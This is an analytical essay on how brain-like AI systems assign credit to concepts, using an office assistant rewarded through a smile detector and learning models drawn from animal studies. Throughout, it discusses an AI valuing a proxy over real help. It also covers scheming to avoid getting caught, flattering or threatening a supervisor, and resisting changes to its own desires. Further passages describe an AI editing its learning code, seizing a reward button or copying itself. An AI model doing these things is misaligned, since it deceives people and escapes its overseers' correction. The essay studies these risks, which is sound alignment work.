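Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain assigned credit to the thought he was having at that moment, he would afterwards expect back pain whenever he thought about the programme. He thinks the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the punch before it updates the Thought Assessors, though a slight false association might remain. The result for the assistant therefore depends heavily on what grabs its attention just before the update, which could well be a smiling face.

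Credit can also go to something that happened hours earlier. People who feel sick develop an aversion to whatever they tasted a few hours before. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper on neurons in the taste area of the cortex. These neurons stay flagged for several hours after they fire (the flag is called an eligibility trace), and he suggests that they get the credit. A long-lasting flag on the concept of help would let the concept gain value from a much later smile, but abstract concepts may not work the way tastes do.

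Byrnes calls another feature "Finders Keepers". Once a concept predicts the reward accurately, no error is left to learn from, so an equally good predictor that appears later gains nothing. A better predictor can still displace the first. Byrnes thinks Finders Keepers is related to blocking, and in the Rescorla-Wagner model they are the same thing.

Overshadowing requires an extra assumption, because neither concept has a head start. Kamin's suggestion about his rats provides one. If the assistant learns about smiles faster than about help, smiles can come to block learning about help within the same training.

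All of this assumes that the assistant doesn't interfere. Byrnes thinks that a person who hates something can sometimes bring themselves to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time. An AGI might find this easier, since it may be able to edit its own Thought Assessors.

### A missing or mistaken concept of help

The concept of help can't be active when the reward arrives if the assistant hasn't learned it yet. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that credit can go only to concepts in the world-model, which contains none when training starts. A smile is a visible pattern, so the assistant will probably form a concept of it well before it understands what people need.

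Suppose the smile has already reached a value of 0.6 when the assistant first forms a concept of help. If the smile is three times as active as help, the two concepts divide the remaining 0.4 in a ratio of nine to one, so the smile ends at 0.96 and help at 0.04. If help had instead reached 0.6 before the assistant could recognise a smile, help would end at 0.64 and the smile at 0.36.

While the assistant lacks the concept of help, a control assistant that never sees a smile would fail too, so the failure isn't overshadowing. By the time the concept forms, the assistant already associates the smile with reward, which makes this a case of blocking. The smile's salience makes it only somewhat worse.

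The assistant might also have a concept that it calls help but that tracks something else. A comment under *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) describes someone who can perceive the moon only as the image they see when they look up, and who will protect that image. An assistant that could detect help only through smiles would be in the same position, because it would have no separate concept of help to compete with the smile.

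Even a good concept can lose credit because the learner is mistaken about the facts. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches someone in the stomach, and the victim mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa and becomes nervous around Jessa. Similarly, if the assistant books a trip and tidies a calendar, and the person smiles about the trip, the assistant may attribute the smile to the calendar and come to value tidy calendars. Byrnes regards human superstitions as failures of the same kind.

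### When help comes before the smile

The two concepts probably share one prediction error if both are active at the same moment, because they compete within the one Thought Assessor that predicts reward. This is less certain if the assistant sees the smile only after recognising that it has helped.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes expects the value function to learn by temporal-difference learning or something similar. This method compares the function's rating at each moment with the reward that follows plus its rating at the next moment, so ratings spread backwards from a reward to the events that lead up to it.

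Suppose the assistant finds a file and recognises that it has helped. At the next moment the person smiles and the reward arrives, while the assistant still has the help in mind. Let the smile have an activity of 3 and help an activity of 1, with a learning rate of 0.05, a reward of 1 and no discount for delay. The two concepts then contribute these amounts to the rating:

| Rewards so far | Smile | Help |
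|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The smile gains more value at first because it is more active, but it later loses that value. At the moment of helping, only the concept of help is active, and its rating rises towards the rating of the moment that always follows. Help and the smile together then predict more than the actual reward, so the error becomes negative. This error lowers the smile's value more than help's, again because the smile is more active. With enough training, help ends up with all the value, however salient the smile is.

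Some of the animal evidence fits this result. In Matzel's rats, too, the cue that started earlier overshadowed one of about equal salience.

However, the calculation depends on when the assistant knows it has helped. If it infers this from the smile, both concepts become active together and the nine-to-one split holds. If the thought of help has faded before the smile appears, the two never compete and each eventually reaches 1, but help keeps its value only as long as smiles follow it. Any other concept that becomes active early enough would also compete strongly with help, so the assistant might come to value the expectation that the person will be pleased.

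### The reward button

Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) comes closest to directly predicting that the obvious event would win. He imagines connecting an AGI's reward function to a physical button on a wall, then promising to press the button whenever the AGI does something useful. He expects that the AGI would come to want people to press the button, though he calls the plan terrible because a capable AGI would try to seize it.

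The AGI would have to see the button being pressed, perhaps on a video feed, and receive the reward a few times. Telling it that the button exists wouldn't be enough. Byrnes doesn't think it would need many rewards, because a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can already make skilful plans to go back.

He expects credit assignment to favour the button press because it is salient and comes reliably and immediately before the reward. He considers more abstract targets, such as a desire to be helpful, much harder to instil. His reasoning matches the overshadowing argument fairly well, but the example combines salience with reliability and good timing, so a less salient event that was just as reliable and immediate might work equally well.

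Byrnes's instructions also give the button a head start. He suggests turning off competing sources of motivation and resetting the value function before the first press. The AGI gets its first few rewards from the button, and its programmers then promise it more in return for work. By the time the AGI is writing an app for someone, the button press already predicts the reward, so Finders Keepers would prevent helpfulness from gaining much value even if helpfulness were the more salient concept.

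The evidence for the prediction is an analogy with addictive drugs. People and animals come to want a drug after trying it, but this doesn't show how credit would divide between two concepts that were both active when the reward arrived.

A commenter contrasts Byrnes's prediction with a story in Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which a person presses a reward button immediately after an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI comes to value putting rubbish away and has no interest in the button. Byrnes replies that the two views are compatible, because Turner argues that an AGI won't inevitably want the button pressed, while Byrnes argues that designers could make it want this if they tried. He adds that Turner was probably thinking of a simpler kind of reinforcement learning, without a learned model of the world.

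In both stories, the AI comes to value what it was doing or noticing when the reward came. Byrnes describes a version in which programmers pause the AGI after it sends an email, score the email while it is paused, and give the reward with no visible sign of where it came from. He thinks sending a good email would then feel satisfying to the AGI. But in a later comment he predicts that it would value seeming to complete the task rather than doing it well, so hiding the obvious proxy may only lead the AGI to value a less obvious one.

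Another of Byrnes's examples suggests that a salient event before a reward may not become desirable. *Self-dialogue* (2025) describes a machine that gives you a cookie whenever something random happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. You want the cookies, and would happily take them from the machine if you could, but you don't start to want clouds for their own sake.

The smile is more like the cookie than the cloud, because it triggers the reward code and nothing else visible comes between them. Help would be the cloud, which matters only for what it brings. The example therefore doesn't count against proxy capture. The example is also confounded, because most people liked cookies long before they met the machine, and that existing liking would block learning about the cloud. An assistant with no earlier liking for smiles might divide the credit differently.

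### Getting caught

Byrnes also considers an AGI whose designers want it to value not misleading people, but can punish it only when they notice that it has misled someone. In *Perils*, he is fairly sure that the AGI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught leads directly to the other person getting annoyed.

If he is right, the proxy has the same advantage as the light in Kamin's experiments, and once it predicts the punishment, the intended concept can gain little strength as a predictor. But it isn't obvious that the AGI would learn about the proxy so much faster than the intended concept. An AGI that gets caught has also misled someone, and it may well know this before that person does.

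*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) gives a better reason to expect the proxy to win. "Behaviorist" is Byrnes's term for a reward function, like the smile detector, that depends only on what is externally visible, such as the AI's actions and their effects. Byrnes argues that designers will never catch every violation, so their rewards will support "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently. He expects the AI's motivation to settle on the second over time.

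This argument is about validity, so it holds even if being misleading and getting caught are equally salient concepts. Suppose the AGI misleads someone repeatedly and gets caught every other time, starting with the first, with a reward of −1 each time it is caught. Each concept has an activity of 1 when present, and the learning rate is 0.2. After eight deceptions, the linear predictor assigns −0.26 to being misleading and −0.48 to getting caught. After 40, the values are −0.07 and −0.88. The AGI acquires some dislike of misleading people, but every deception that goes unpunished weakens it.

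Overshadowing would matter most if the designers caught every deception during training. The intended concept and the proxy would then predict the reward equally well, and their relative salience would determine how much credit each received. If the designers miss some deceptions, the proxy predicts the reward better, so it can win even if it is no more salient.

*What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an advanced introduction to AI alignment, reaches a similar conclusion about honesty. It considers a chatbot whose value function can read the chatbot's internal predictions and learns from human ratings. At first, the value function might respond to something as simple as whether the user is likely to say "great" or "amazing". It might later learn to penalise statements that differ from the chatbot's own beliefs, because users often notice falsehoods and give them low ratings.

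But the chatbot also has beliefs about what the user believes. Comparing a statement with those beliefs is about as simple, and it predicts the ratings better because it is also right when a user accepts a falsehood or wrongly marks down a true statement. The essay therefore predicts that "say what the user believes" will displace honesty or prevent the value function from learning it. It also warns that a real network could learn something much messier.

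### Could help be the simpler concept?

John Wentworth gives a reason for more optimism in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He puts the chance that deep learning produces aligned AI without any special effort at about 10%. He first considers whether a powerful unsupervised learner, which learns from data without labels or rewards, would form a concept of human values. If it did, later training might only need to connect the AI's motivation to that concept.

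In Byrnes's paraphrase, the later training could settle on a fairly simple model of human values or on a more complicated model of how the designers collected their data. The complicated model would fit the data better, but Wentworth hopes that some noise in the data would keep the AI from learning it.

Wentworth's argument is a decent one against some of the office assistant's possible proxies. "The camera's software has found an upturned mouth in good light" is more complicated than "the person got help", at least for a system that understands people. But "the person is smiling" is simple too, so the argument is weakest against obvious proxies like this one.

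It is also unclear how simple the intended concept is. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind, including AIs, will use roughly the same high-level concepts as people. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers this plausible for trees but less certain for helpfulness and kindness, which may be relatively simple without being as natural as they seem to us. Its author guesses that helpfulness won't be extremely complex for an AI to represent, but the value function might still learn a jumble of patterns that happens to predict reward and has no good description in human terms.

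The same essay warns against expecting a learning process to find the solution a person would think of first. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, rather than to breed less as one might have expected.

Byrnes doubts that the intended concept is simpler in the cases that worry him. An AGI needs the same model of what the other person believes whether it is trying to avoid misleading them or trying to avoid getting caught. He also doesn't think a preference for simple concepts would be strong enough to overcome the evidence from rewards. MuZero, an AI that learned to play video games, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a future AGI could surely learn an exception for rules that nobody is enforcing.

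He allows that simplicity could break a tie if there were no evidence either way. Salience plays the same role in overshadowing. If smiles and help always occurred together, an assistant with a simple, active concept of help might value help a good deal. But the designers would need the two to occur together for almost every reward, and nobody has tested how a value function would choose between two such concepts.

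### From value to behaviour

Even if smiles gain most of the value, the assistant may still choose to help. With the ratings from the original calculation, a plan that produces both help and a smile is worth 1, and a plan to flatter someone into smiling is worth 0.9. The assistant would prefer to help if it were sure of succeeding. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and flattery always works, it would switch to flattery once its chance of helping fell below 90%.

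When nobody will smile, help is worth 0.1. The assistant might still help if no other action were worth more, but a fairly small drawback would be enough to stop it. If it instead used the ratings after 50 rewards in the temporal-difference example, flattery would be worth only 0.09, and the assistant would attempt even quite difficult jobs.

A capable assistant would presumably understand that its designers wanted it to help people. Byrnes replies that understanding a goal isn't the same as adopting it. He quotes a thought experiment by Scott Alexander in which aliens arrive, explain that they created humanity, and say they meant us to eat our children. We could believe them and still refuse to let them correct the mistake. An assistant that values smiles might likewise use its understanding of the designers mainly to predict what would make them smile.

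The assistant's response to plans unlike anything in its training is harder to predict. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes notes that many value functions fit any given history of rewards, and that one of them, which values the reward signal itself, fits every possible history. To evaluate a new thought, the assistant's value function has to match pieces of it to old thoughts that led to reward. A plan to put a cheerful photograph in front of the camera contains a smile but no happy person. The training rewards don't determine how the assistant would rate this plan, because smiles on camera and people's pleasure had always gone together in training.

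## Would more experience correct the proxy?

More experience would correct the proxy only if the reward depended on help and the assistant sometimes encountered smiles and help separately. If a smile detector determines the reward, more experience would make the assistant care even less about helping. The table shows where the Rescorla-Wagner model ends up if the smile has a salience of 0.4 and help 0.1, and the assistant starts from the 0.8/0.2 split those saliences produce.

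| What the assistant experiences | Smile | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles and help always occur together | Stays at 0.8 | Stays at 0.2 |
| They sometimes separate, and the reward follows help | Falls to 0 | Rises to 1 |
| They sometimes separate, and the reward follows the smile | Rises to 1 | Falls to 0 |

If smiles and help always occur together, their learned values already add up to the reward. That leaves no prediction error, so further rewards would not change either value.

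With a smile detector, separating the smile from help does produce prediction errors, but they strengthen the smile's value and weaken help's. Suppose the assistant alternates between flattering someone on camera, which earns the reward, and helping someone off camera, which earns nothing. The first flattery raises the smile's value from 0.8 to 0.84, and the first off-camera help lowers help's value from 0.2 to 0.19. After 12 rounds the values are 0.99 and 0.11. Even if help had started at 0.8 and the smile at 0.2, the smile would overtake help in the fourth round. An assistant that came to value help by luck could therefore lose that value by learning more about what its designers' code measures.

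### Twelve cycles of correction

Suppose the designers replace the camera with a supervisor who checks every job and gives the reward only if the person got help. In each cycle, the assistant first flatters someone into smiling and gets no reward, then helps someone, who also smiles, and gets the reward.

On the first flattery, the smile predicts 0.8 and no reward comes. With β at 0.5, the smile loses 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16, which leaves it at 0.64. When the assistant then helps someone, the smile and help together predict 0.84, so the error is 0.16. The smile gains 0.032 and help gains 0.008, so the cycle ends with the smile at 0.672 and help at 0.208.

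| Cycles completed | Smile | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 0.271 |
| 11 | 0.376 | 0.375 |
| 12 | 0.366 | 0.391 |
| 50 | 0.134 | 0.777 |
| 81 | 0.059 | 0.901 |

Help's value overtakes the smile's in the twelfth cycle but takes 81 cycles to reach 0.9. The delay is mostly due to help's low salience. Each unrewarded smile leaves room for help to gain value, but at the next reward four fifths of the available value goes back to the smile. If help were as salient as the smile and still started at 0.2, its value would overtake the smile's in the fifth cycle and reach 0.9 in the twenty-fifth.

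Correction is slower still if the assistant rarely sees a smile without help. Suppose this happens once in every 100 occasions, and the other 99 bring both smile and help, followed by the reward. Over those 99 occasions the smile regains most of the value it lost, so each unrewarded smile ends up moving only 4% of the smile's value to help. Help's value still overtakes the smile's after 12 unrewarded smiles, but those now take about 1,200 occasions. If help's salience were 0.01 and the values started from the split for that salience, overtaking would take 137 unrewarded smiles, or nearly 14,000 occasions.

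### Validity against salience in animals

Animals learn less about a cue when something else predicts the outcome better. *The fate of redundant cues* (Jones and Pearce, 2014) describes the classic demonstration, an experiment on rats that Allan Wagner and colleagues published in 1968. Every trial combined a shared cue with one of two companion cues. For one group, the outcome always followed when the shared cue came with the first companion and never when it came with the second. For the other group, the outcome followed half the trials with each companion. The shared cue therefore preceded the outcome equally often in both groups, but it had much less control over the rats' behaviour in the first group, where the companions were better predictors.

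This is called the relative-validity effect. *Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* also reports it in rats, measured by how much a cue stopped them from licking, and Baetu, Baker and colleagues (2005) found very similar results in people and rats. Once the supervisor takes over, the smile is much like the shared cue, because it comes both with and without the reward, while help reliably predicts the reward.

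*Overshadowing, but not relative validity, between the elements of an outcome* (Quigley and Haselgrove, 2023) describes relative validity and overshadowing as two findings that inspired the Rescorla-Wagner model. However, to explain relative validity, the model needs the extra assumption that the animal learns faster from the outcome than from its absence. If all three cues are equally salient and the two learning rates are equal, the shared cue ends with a strength of 1/3 in both groups. If the animal learns twice as fast from the outcome, the shared cue still ends at 1/3 in the group with the reliable companion cues but reaches 4/9 in the other group.

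Jones and Pearce found a further problem for the model when they trained rats to expect sugar water and compared two kinds of redundant cue. The first cue always came before sugar water, but always together with another cue that also signalled sugar water on its own. The second came before sugar water when paired with one cue and before nothing when paired with a different one. The model gives the first cue a strength of 0, because its companion already fully predicts the sugar water, and the second a strength of 1/3. But the rats visited the dispenser more during the first cue.

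The difference was clear in the first test and absent in the second, but it was significant when the researchers combined the two. Another experiment, with separate groups, found the effect again. If a value function behaved like these rats, a redundant concept of help that had always preceded the reward might keep more value than the model predicts, and smiles that were followed by a reward only half the time might keep less.

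None of these experiments was designed to make the less valid cue more salient. Hall, Mackintosh, Goodall and Dal Martello (1977), in *Loss of control by a less valid or by a less salient stimulus*, asked whether salience can have the same effect as validity. They first trained animals on a faint cue alone, with a reward every time. They then gave rewards only when the faint cue came with a more salient one. In two experiments with pigeons and one on conditioned suppression in rats, the faint cue lost some of its control over the animals' behaviour.

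The faint cue remained a perfect predictor throughout, so the Rescorla-Wagner model does not predict a drop in its strength. The result also counts against Byrnes's "Finders Keepers", under which the first good predictor keeps its credit. Perhaps the salient cue drew attention away from the faint one, which would reduce responding even if the animals still knew what the faint cue predicted. Likewise, teaching the office assistant to value help before it ever sees a smile might not protect that value, even if smiles and help always occurred together afterward.

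Weight decay can cause the same thing in the linear predictor with activities of 3 for the smile and 1 for help. Many neural networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If help starts with a value of 1 and the smile with 0, weight decay keeps reducing the weight for help. The small errors that result let both concepts gain value, and the smile gains more because it is more active. Eventually the values approach 0.9 for the smile and 0.1 for help, just as if help had never had a head start. So "stays at 0.8" in the first table is true of the plain learning rule but may not be of a real learner.

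The evidence from people doesn't suggest that they always rely on the most salient cue. In two studies, *Relative salience versus relative validity* (2014) found more blocking of cues with high "semantic salience" than of less salient cues. When an earlier cue had made a later one redundant, participants responded less to the later cue if it was salient. Salience made no such difference for the control cues. Earlier work with patches of coloured dots found less blocking of salient cues, so the type of salience may matter. In the second study, eye tracking showed that salience and validity both affected where people looked. A learner might therefore easily dismiss a salient smile once the learner had a better predictor.

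The 2023 paper *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann and colleagues, studies the same conflict in neural networks. It uses "predictivity" for how useful a feature is for finding the right answer and "availability" for how easily a network can extract it. These correspond roughly to validity and salience. Their nonlinear networks were biased towards the available feature, so the linear calculation may overstate help's ability to overtake the smile.

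A network can also memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut, as the linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* did. By that paper's explanation, more training on the same examples would not fix this, because gradient descent was already moving towards that solution. An assistant might likewise learn that smiles from three people bring no reward, and continue to value everyone else's. The designers would need to add enough new exceptions that valuing help became easier to learn than a list of names.

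### Does a mistaken value correct itself?

An assistant that acts on a mistaken value will often produce evidence that the value is wrong. Byrnes makes this argument about goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its past rewards but makes it act wrongly in a new situation. If a new plan looks good to an AGI only because its value function has generalized badly, the AGI will try the plan and get less reward than it expected. The value function then updates, and the AGI no longer makes that particular mistake.

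He gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Early in training, it would have learned that losing the queen is bad. A strong version can still recognise a good queen sacrifice later, because it keeps playing and learning from the results.

This argument works only if the AGI keeps learning while it is in use. If its designers froze its values before release, it would learn nothing from a failed plan. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to learn continuously, as people do.

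If the supervisor controls the rewards, unrewarded flattery should correct the assistant's liking for smiles. Seven unrewarded flatteries in a row would bring the smile from 0.8 to below help's 0.2. With the smile detector, flattery earns reward, so the assistant has nothing to correct. Byrnes makes a similar point about human history. Someone looking at people 100,000 years ago might not have predicted ice cream, video games or fentanyl, but people found or invented all of them, and they strongly trigger the brain's innate rewards. He sees these as successes at getting reward and expects powerful AI to find such opportunities too.

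Some generalisations never meet any contrary evidence. A critic of Byrnes's argument compares a person who values all sentient minds, including any that might run on computers, with one who values only biological humans. The critic argues that both would receive the same rewards in ordinary life, so neither would get an error signal. Byrnes disputes the example because he thinks human social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, and that believing a computer program is suffering could trigger them. Such a belief would not trigger a reward function that responds only to a supervisor's button.

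Self-correction also works better when the assistant overrates something than when it underrates it. An assistant that overrates flattery will try it and learn that it earns less than expected. One that underrates help may never try helping without a smile, because some other activity looks better. Suppose such help would now earn a reward of 1, but the assistant rates it at 0.2 and can always find something it rates at 0.3. If it always chooses the option it rates higher, it never discovers its mistake. The assistant partly chooses what it learns from, unlike a rat that an experimenter can make listen to a noise.

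This can happen without the assistant intending it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a more worrying version, in which an agent understands how experiences change its desires and avoids some of them to prevent that. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. For example, he has never smoked, because he might well find cigarettes rewarding and doesn't want to become addicted.

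Whether this is good for the designers depends on what the agent already values. If the assistant had come to value help despite the smile detector, it might avoid flattering anyone so that it didn't come to value smiles. If it already valued smiles, and the designers planned a week in which smiles would earn nothing, it might avoid making anyone smile that week. A capable AGI might also control its learning more directly, for example by finding and changing the code that sets its learning rate. People can't easily do anything comparable, since brain surgery is much harder than editing software.

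An AGI would often have a reason to protect its desires, because if it stopped wanting its current goals, it could expect to pursue them less. Byrnes imagines a man several years into a nuclear disarmament project when someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would make him content with the world as it is. He would refuse, because losing his motivation would endanger the project.

Byrnes considers this a strong default but not a certainty. People often welcome the changes in their desires that come with age and call them wisdom, although a cynic might say they are making the best of something they can't prevent. An AGI might have other desires that made it accept correction, or it might want to resist and be unable to. For the office assistant, much would depend on whether it cared about smiles far in the future, because an assistant that cared only about the next smile would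 have little reason to protect its liking for smiles.

The other exception is an action that the AGI can't undo. When an assistant's flattery fails, it does little harm and the assistant learns from the failure. But if a misjudged plan leads the AGI to rewrite its own reward function or copy itself to other computers, a disappointing result may come too late to correct the AGI. The original reward code might no longer control what the AGI learns, or the designers might no longer control the copies. Byrnes agrees that how the AGI generalises from its earlier rewards matters very much in such cases, because it may get only one attempt.

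### Too little updating or too much

If more experience can make an AGI exploit a flawed reward, the designers might try to stop its values from changing once they look right. This is conceivable because learning a fact and acquiring a desire are separate processes, as in Byrnes's cocaine example. An AGI has to keep learning about the world to do anything important, but its designers could in principle reduce or switch off the learning that changes its desires.

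It is difficult to know when to turn off value updates. If the designers did so after five cycles of the supervisor's training, the assistant would be left with a value of 0.465 for smiles and 0.271 for help, and would permanently prefer smiles. If they waited until 50 cycles, it would value help far more than smiles. The order in which the assistant formed its concepts, or a few accidental rewards at the start, could also have a lasting effect. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting, where the reward function has corrected the AGI's desires too little.

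Continued learning becomes over-sculpting if the reward function has flaws, as Byrnes expects it will. The supervisor is better than the smile detector but can still make mistakes. Once the assistant has learned that flattery doesn't work, it might discover that a convincing but useless report gets the reward as reliably as a useful one. If it then learns that threatening the supervisor works even when the report is bad, the reward depends on the supervisor's approval rather than on help. The same learning that moved value from smiles to help would then move it from help to approval. Byrnes compares this to a river that "wants to flow into the sea", since learning keeps moving the AGI's desires towards whatever the reward function actually rewards.

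The assistant's values could therefore be closest to what the designers intended partway through training. But the designers couldn't identify that point from the prediction error, which might keep falling as the assistant learned to exploit the supervisor. They also couldn't rely on the assistant's behaviour, because an assistant that values approval may act exactly like one that values helping until it finds a safe way to cheat.

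Byrnes doesn't expect the usual remedies for overfitting to solve the problem. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data that don't appear in new data. Techniques such as weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can make this less likely. But the supervisor's weakness for convincing reports would still lead to rewards in new situations, so a value function that had learned about it would be generalising correctly from the designers' mistake.

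Stopping the updates also leaves a problem that gets worse as the AGI learns more about the world, because the concept of help that it values may change. An assistant that learned about help from finding lost files and booking travel might later have to decide whether it counts as help to make a decision for someone, or to change what the person wants so that the task becomes easier. If its values no longer respond to reward, later rewards cannot correct a bad answer. Byrnes calls this the problem of concept extrapolation, and considers it and the lasting effects of early accidents the main dangers of under-sculpting.

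He has no general solution and describes the choice as "pick your poison". He thinks that stopping all value updates at a fixed time is too crude to work. More selective interventions might do better by letting the reward change some desires in some situations while protecting others.

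## What could designers change so that the intended concept wins?

Designers could vary the proxy, train the intended concept first, or bypass credit assignment and set a concept's value themselves. Most of these changes affect only how two concepts divide the credit while both predict the reward equally well. None of them fixes a reward that actually follows the proxy. Even if one of them left the office assistant with a value of 1 for help and 0 for smiles, further training with the smile detector could reverse this.

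### Many proxies instead of one

Designers could reward the assistant in several kinds of situation, each with a different visible sign of success. One person might smile, another might send a thank-you note, and a third might press a thumbs-up key, but all of them have been helped. The concept of help can then gain value from every reward, while each sign can gain value only from the rewards it accompanies.

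The final split follows from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. On each trial, help gains α_c × β × error and the sign that is present gains α_p × β × error, where α_c is the salience of the concept and α_p is the salience of each sign. If all the values start at zero, help's value divided by α_c always equals the total value of the signs divided by α_p. Learning stops when help and the sign add up to 1 in every situation. Each sign must then have a value of 1 − V_c, where V_c is the value of help, so

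V_c / α_c = N × (1 − V_c) / α_p

and therefore

V_c = N × α_c / (N × α_c + α_p)

With saliences of 0.1 for help and 0.4 for each sign, the values are:

| Number of situations | Help | Each sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 76 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The order of the situations doesn't matter as long as the assistant keeps encountering all of them. But a fainter concept needs many more situations. If help's salience were 0.01, help would need 40 situations to reach a value of 0.5.

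The model predicts this, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the nearest finding, from two experiments, a cue whose duration varied from trial to trial overshadowed its companion less than a cue of fixed duration did, even though the average duration was equal. But the varying cue was still a single cue, and the formula is about many different ones.

The formula fails if the situations have a proxy in common. Smiles, thank-you notes and thumbs-up keys all suggest that the person is pleased, and the assistant may well have a concept of that. If this concept has a salience of 0.4, its value after training in 16 situations is 0.76, compared with 0.19 for help and 0.05 for each sign. Adding more situations could never raise the value of help above 0.2, because help and the common proxy gain value from the same rewards. The designers would need some rewarded situations in which the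 person gets help without being pleased, such as when the assistant correctly refuses to book a flight that the person can't afford.

A second problem appears when the assistant can produce several signs at once. After training in 16 situations without a common proxy, a single sign is worth only 0.2. But if the value function adds up the values of active concepts, a plan to obtain six signs without helping anyone is worth 1.2, more than the 1.0 for helping someone and obtaining one sign. Training would not have included any such combination, so it would not have corrected this rating.

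### Training the concept first

Blocking could benefit the designers if help predicted the reward before the assistant saw a smile. For example, they could pay people to check the first jobs off camera, then switch to the cheaper smile detector. The assistant would need a usable concept of help before the switch.

The checks would have to continue for some time. After 16 rewarded jobs without a smile, help would have a value of 0.56. If smiles then accompanied every reward, help would end at 0.65 and the smile at 0.35. After 59 such jobs, help would already be at 0.95 when the smiles began, and the smile would end at 0.04.

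Theodor found something similar in conditioned fear, where a more intense first cue blocked the second more strongly. The Rescorla-Wagner model explains this only if training on the first cue stops early, because it predicts that with enough training a faint cue will block as well as an intense one.

Real learners don't always follow this rule. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* (Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay, 2023) cites experiments on animals and people in which a salient added cue was harder to block, although another study of people found the reverse. In the 1977 experiments on pigeons and rats by Hall and colleagues, a faint cue that was trained first still lost some control over behavior when a salient one was added.

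Some human learning shows no competition between cues. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, found neither blocking nor overshadowing when people picked up links between words and colours without instructions to learn them. *Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition* makes a similar claim about attribute conditioning, in which people come to see something as healthy, for instance, because it appeared with something healthy. If a value function learned in this way, smiles would not stop help from gaining value, but designers could not keep smiles from gaining value by training on help first.

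### Making the proxy less salient

Animals often learn slowly about a cue they have met many times without any outcome, an effect called latent inhibition. This suggests that designers could show the assistant thousands of smiles before training, without rewarding any of them. In 1974, Carr found that exposing animals to a light alone weakened the light's later ability to overshadow a noise.

If familiarity reduced the smile's salience from 0.4 to 0.08, as in the earlier example with the loud noise, help would gain slightly more than half of the value. This works only if the assistant does not become equally familiar with help. In the model of dynamic salience that Sosa and Treviño use, a cue can also gain less value than its companion because the animal has already met that cue without an outcome. If help's salience fell by the same proportion, from 0.1 to 0.02, the split would be 0.8 to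 0.2 again.

The animal evidence on this last point is less discouraging than the model. In *Overshadowing and latent inhibition counteract each other* (1998), Blaisdell and his colleagues first exposed rats to a cue without an outcome, then trained it together with an overshadowing cue. Either treatment alone normally weakens the response to the cue, but rats given both responded about as strongly as if they had received neither. The treatments no longer counteracted each other when they took place in different surroundings.

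Familiarity can also speed up learning. *Human latent inhibition* describes early maze experiments in which unrewarded exposure to the maze sometimes improved rats' later learning and sometimes interfered with it. Holland (2017), in *Stimulus preexposure speeds or slows subsequent acquisition of associative learning*, trained rats to expect sugar and found both effects. The effect depended on how he tested the rats, which response he measured, and how closely the exposure phase resembled training. In one case, rats learned faster to go to the food cup if they already knew the light or sound that signalled the sugar.

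The main obstacle in an AGI is that a plain value function has no latent inhibition. Before training, the smile has a value of 0 and brings no reward, so there is no prediction error and the value function doesn't change. Designers would have to add a rule that lowers the learning rate for familiar inputs. If they already know which input represents a smile, lowering its learning rate directly would be easier.

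Another option is to delay the reward. *Temporal and Spatial Contiguity Are Necessary for Competition Between Events*, by Herrera, Alcalá and colleagues (2022), found less overshadowing in people when there was a gap between the signal and the outcome. In the second experiment, however, people saw each signal only four times and had not learned to tell rewarded from unrewarded signals very well.

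Delaying the reward could help if the assistant's memory of the smile faded faster than its thought of having helped. If the smile's activity dropped from 3 to 1 while help's stayed at 1, the two would share the value equally instead of nine to one in the smile's favor. But the assistant might have moved on to another task by then, and whatever it was thinking about when the reward arrived would share the credit.

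Designers might also consider a decoy, like the ice cream in the chemotherapy study, which *Psychology of Learning* calls a "scapegoat". A loud beep with every reward would take value from the smile in the same way, but it would also take value from help. If the beep had a salience of 0.5, the final values would be 0.5 for the beep, 0.4 for the smile and 0.1 for help, so the smile would still be worth four times as much as help.

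### Teaching which kind of cue matters

Experience with one set of cues can affect how people learn about new cues of the same kind. Alcalá and colleagues tested whether such experience protects a cue from overshadowing. Participants imagined a machine that gives electric shocks and learned which warning signs predicted a shock. The signs were coloured squares, Chinese characters, or a character on top of a coloured square, and none of the participants could read Chinese. Later they rated each colour and character alone, from 0 (definitely no shock) to 100 (definitely a shock).

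The first experiment varied how long people saw the signs before responding, and the analysis included 99 people. They learned about colours more easily than characters. When the signs appeared for one second, people rated a character trained in a pair 21 points lower than a character trained alone. For colours, the difference was 10 points and not statistically significant. When the signs appeared for nine seconds, people rated the paired colour and the paired character almost identically, but both were still 17 to 19 points below the cues trained alone. More time therefore made overshadowing similar for the two kinds of cue but did not reduce it.

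In the second experiment, participants first learned about other colours and characters. Only the colour predicted the shock for one group, and only the character did for another. A third group had to use the combination, because no single colour or character was informative. The table shows how many points lower participants rated a cue trained in a pair than a similar cue trained alone.

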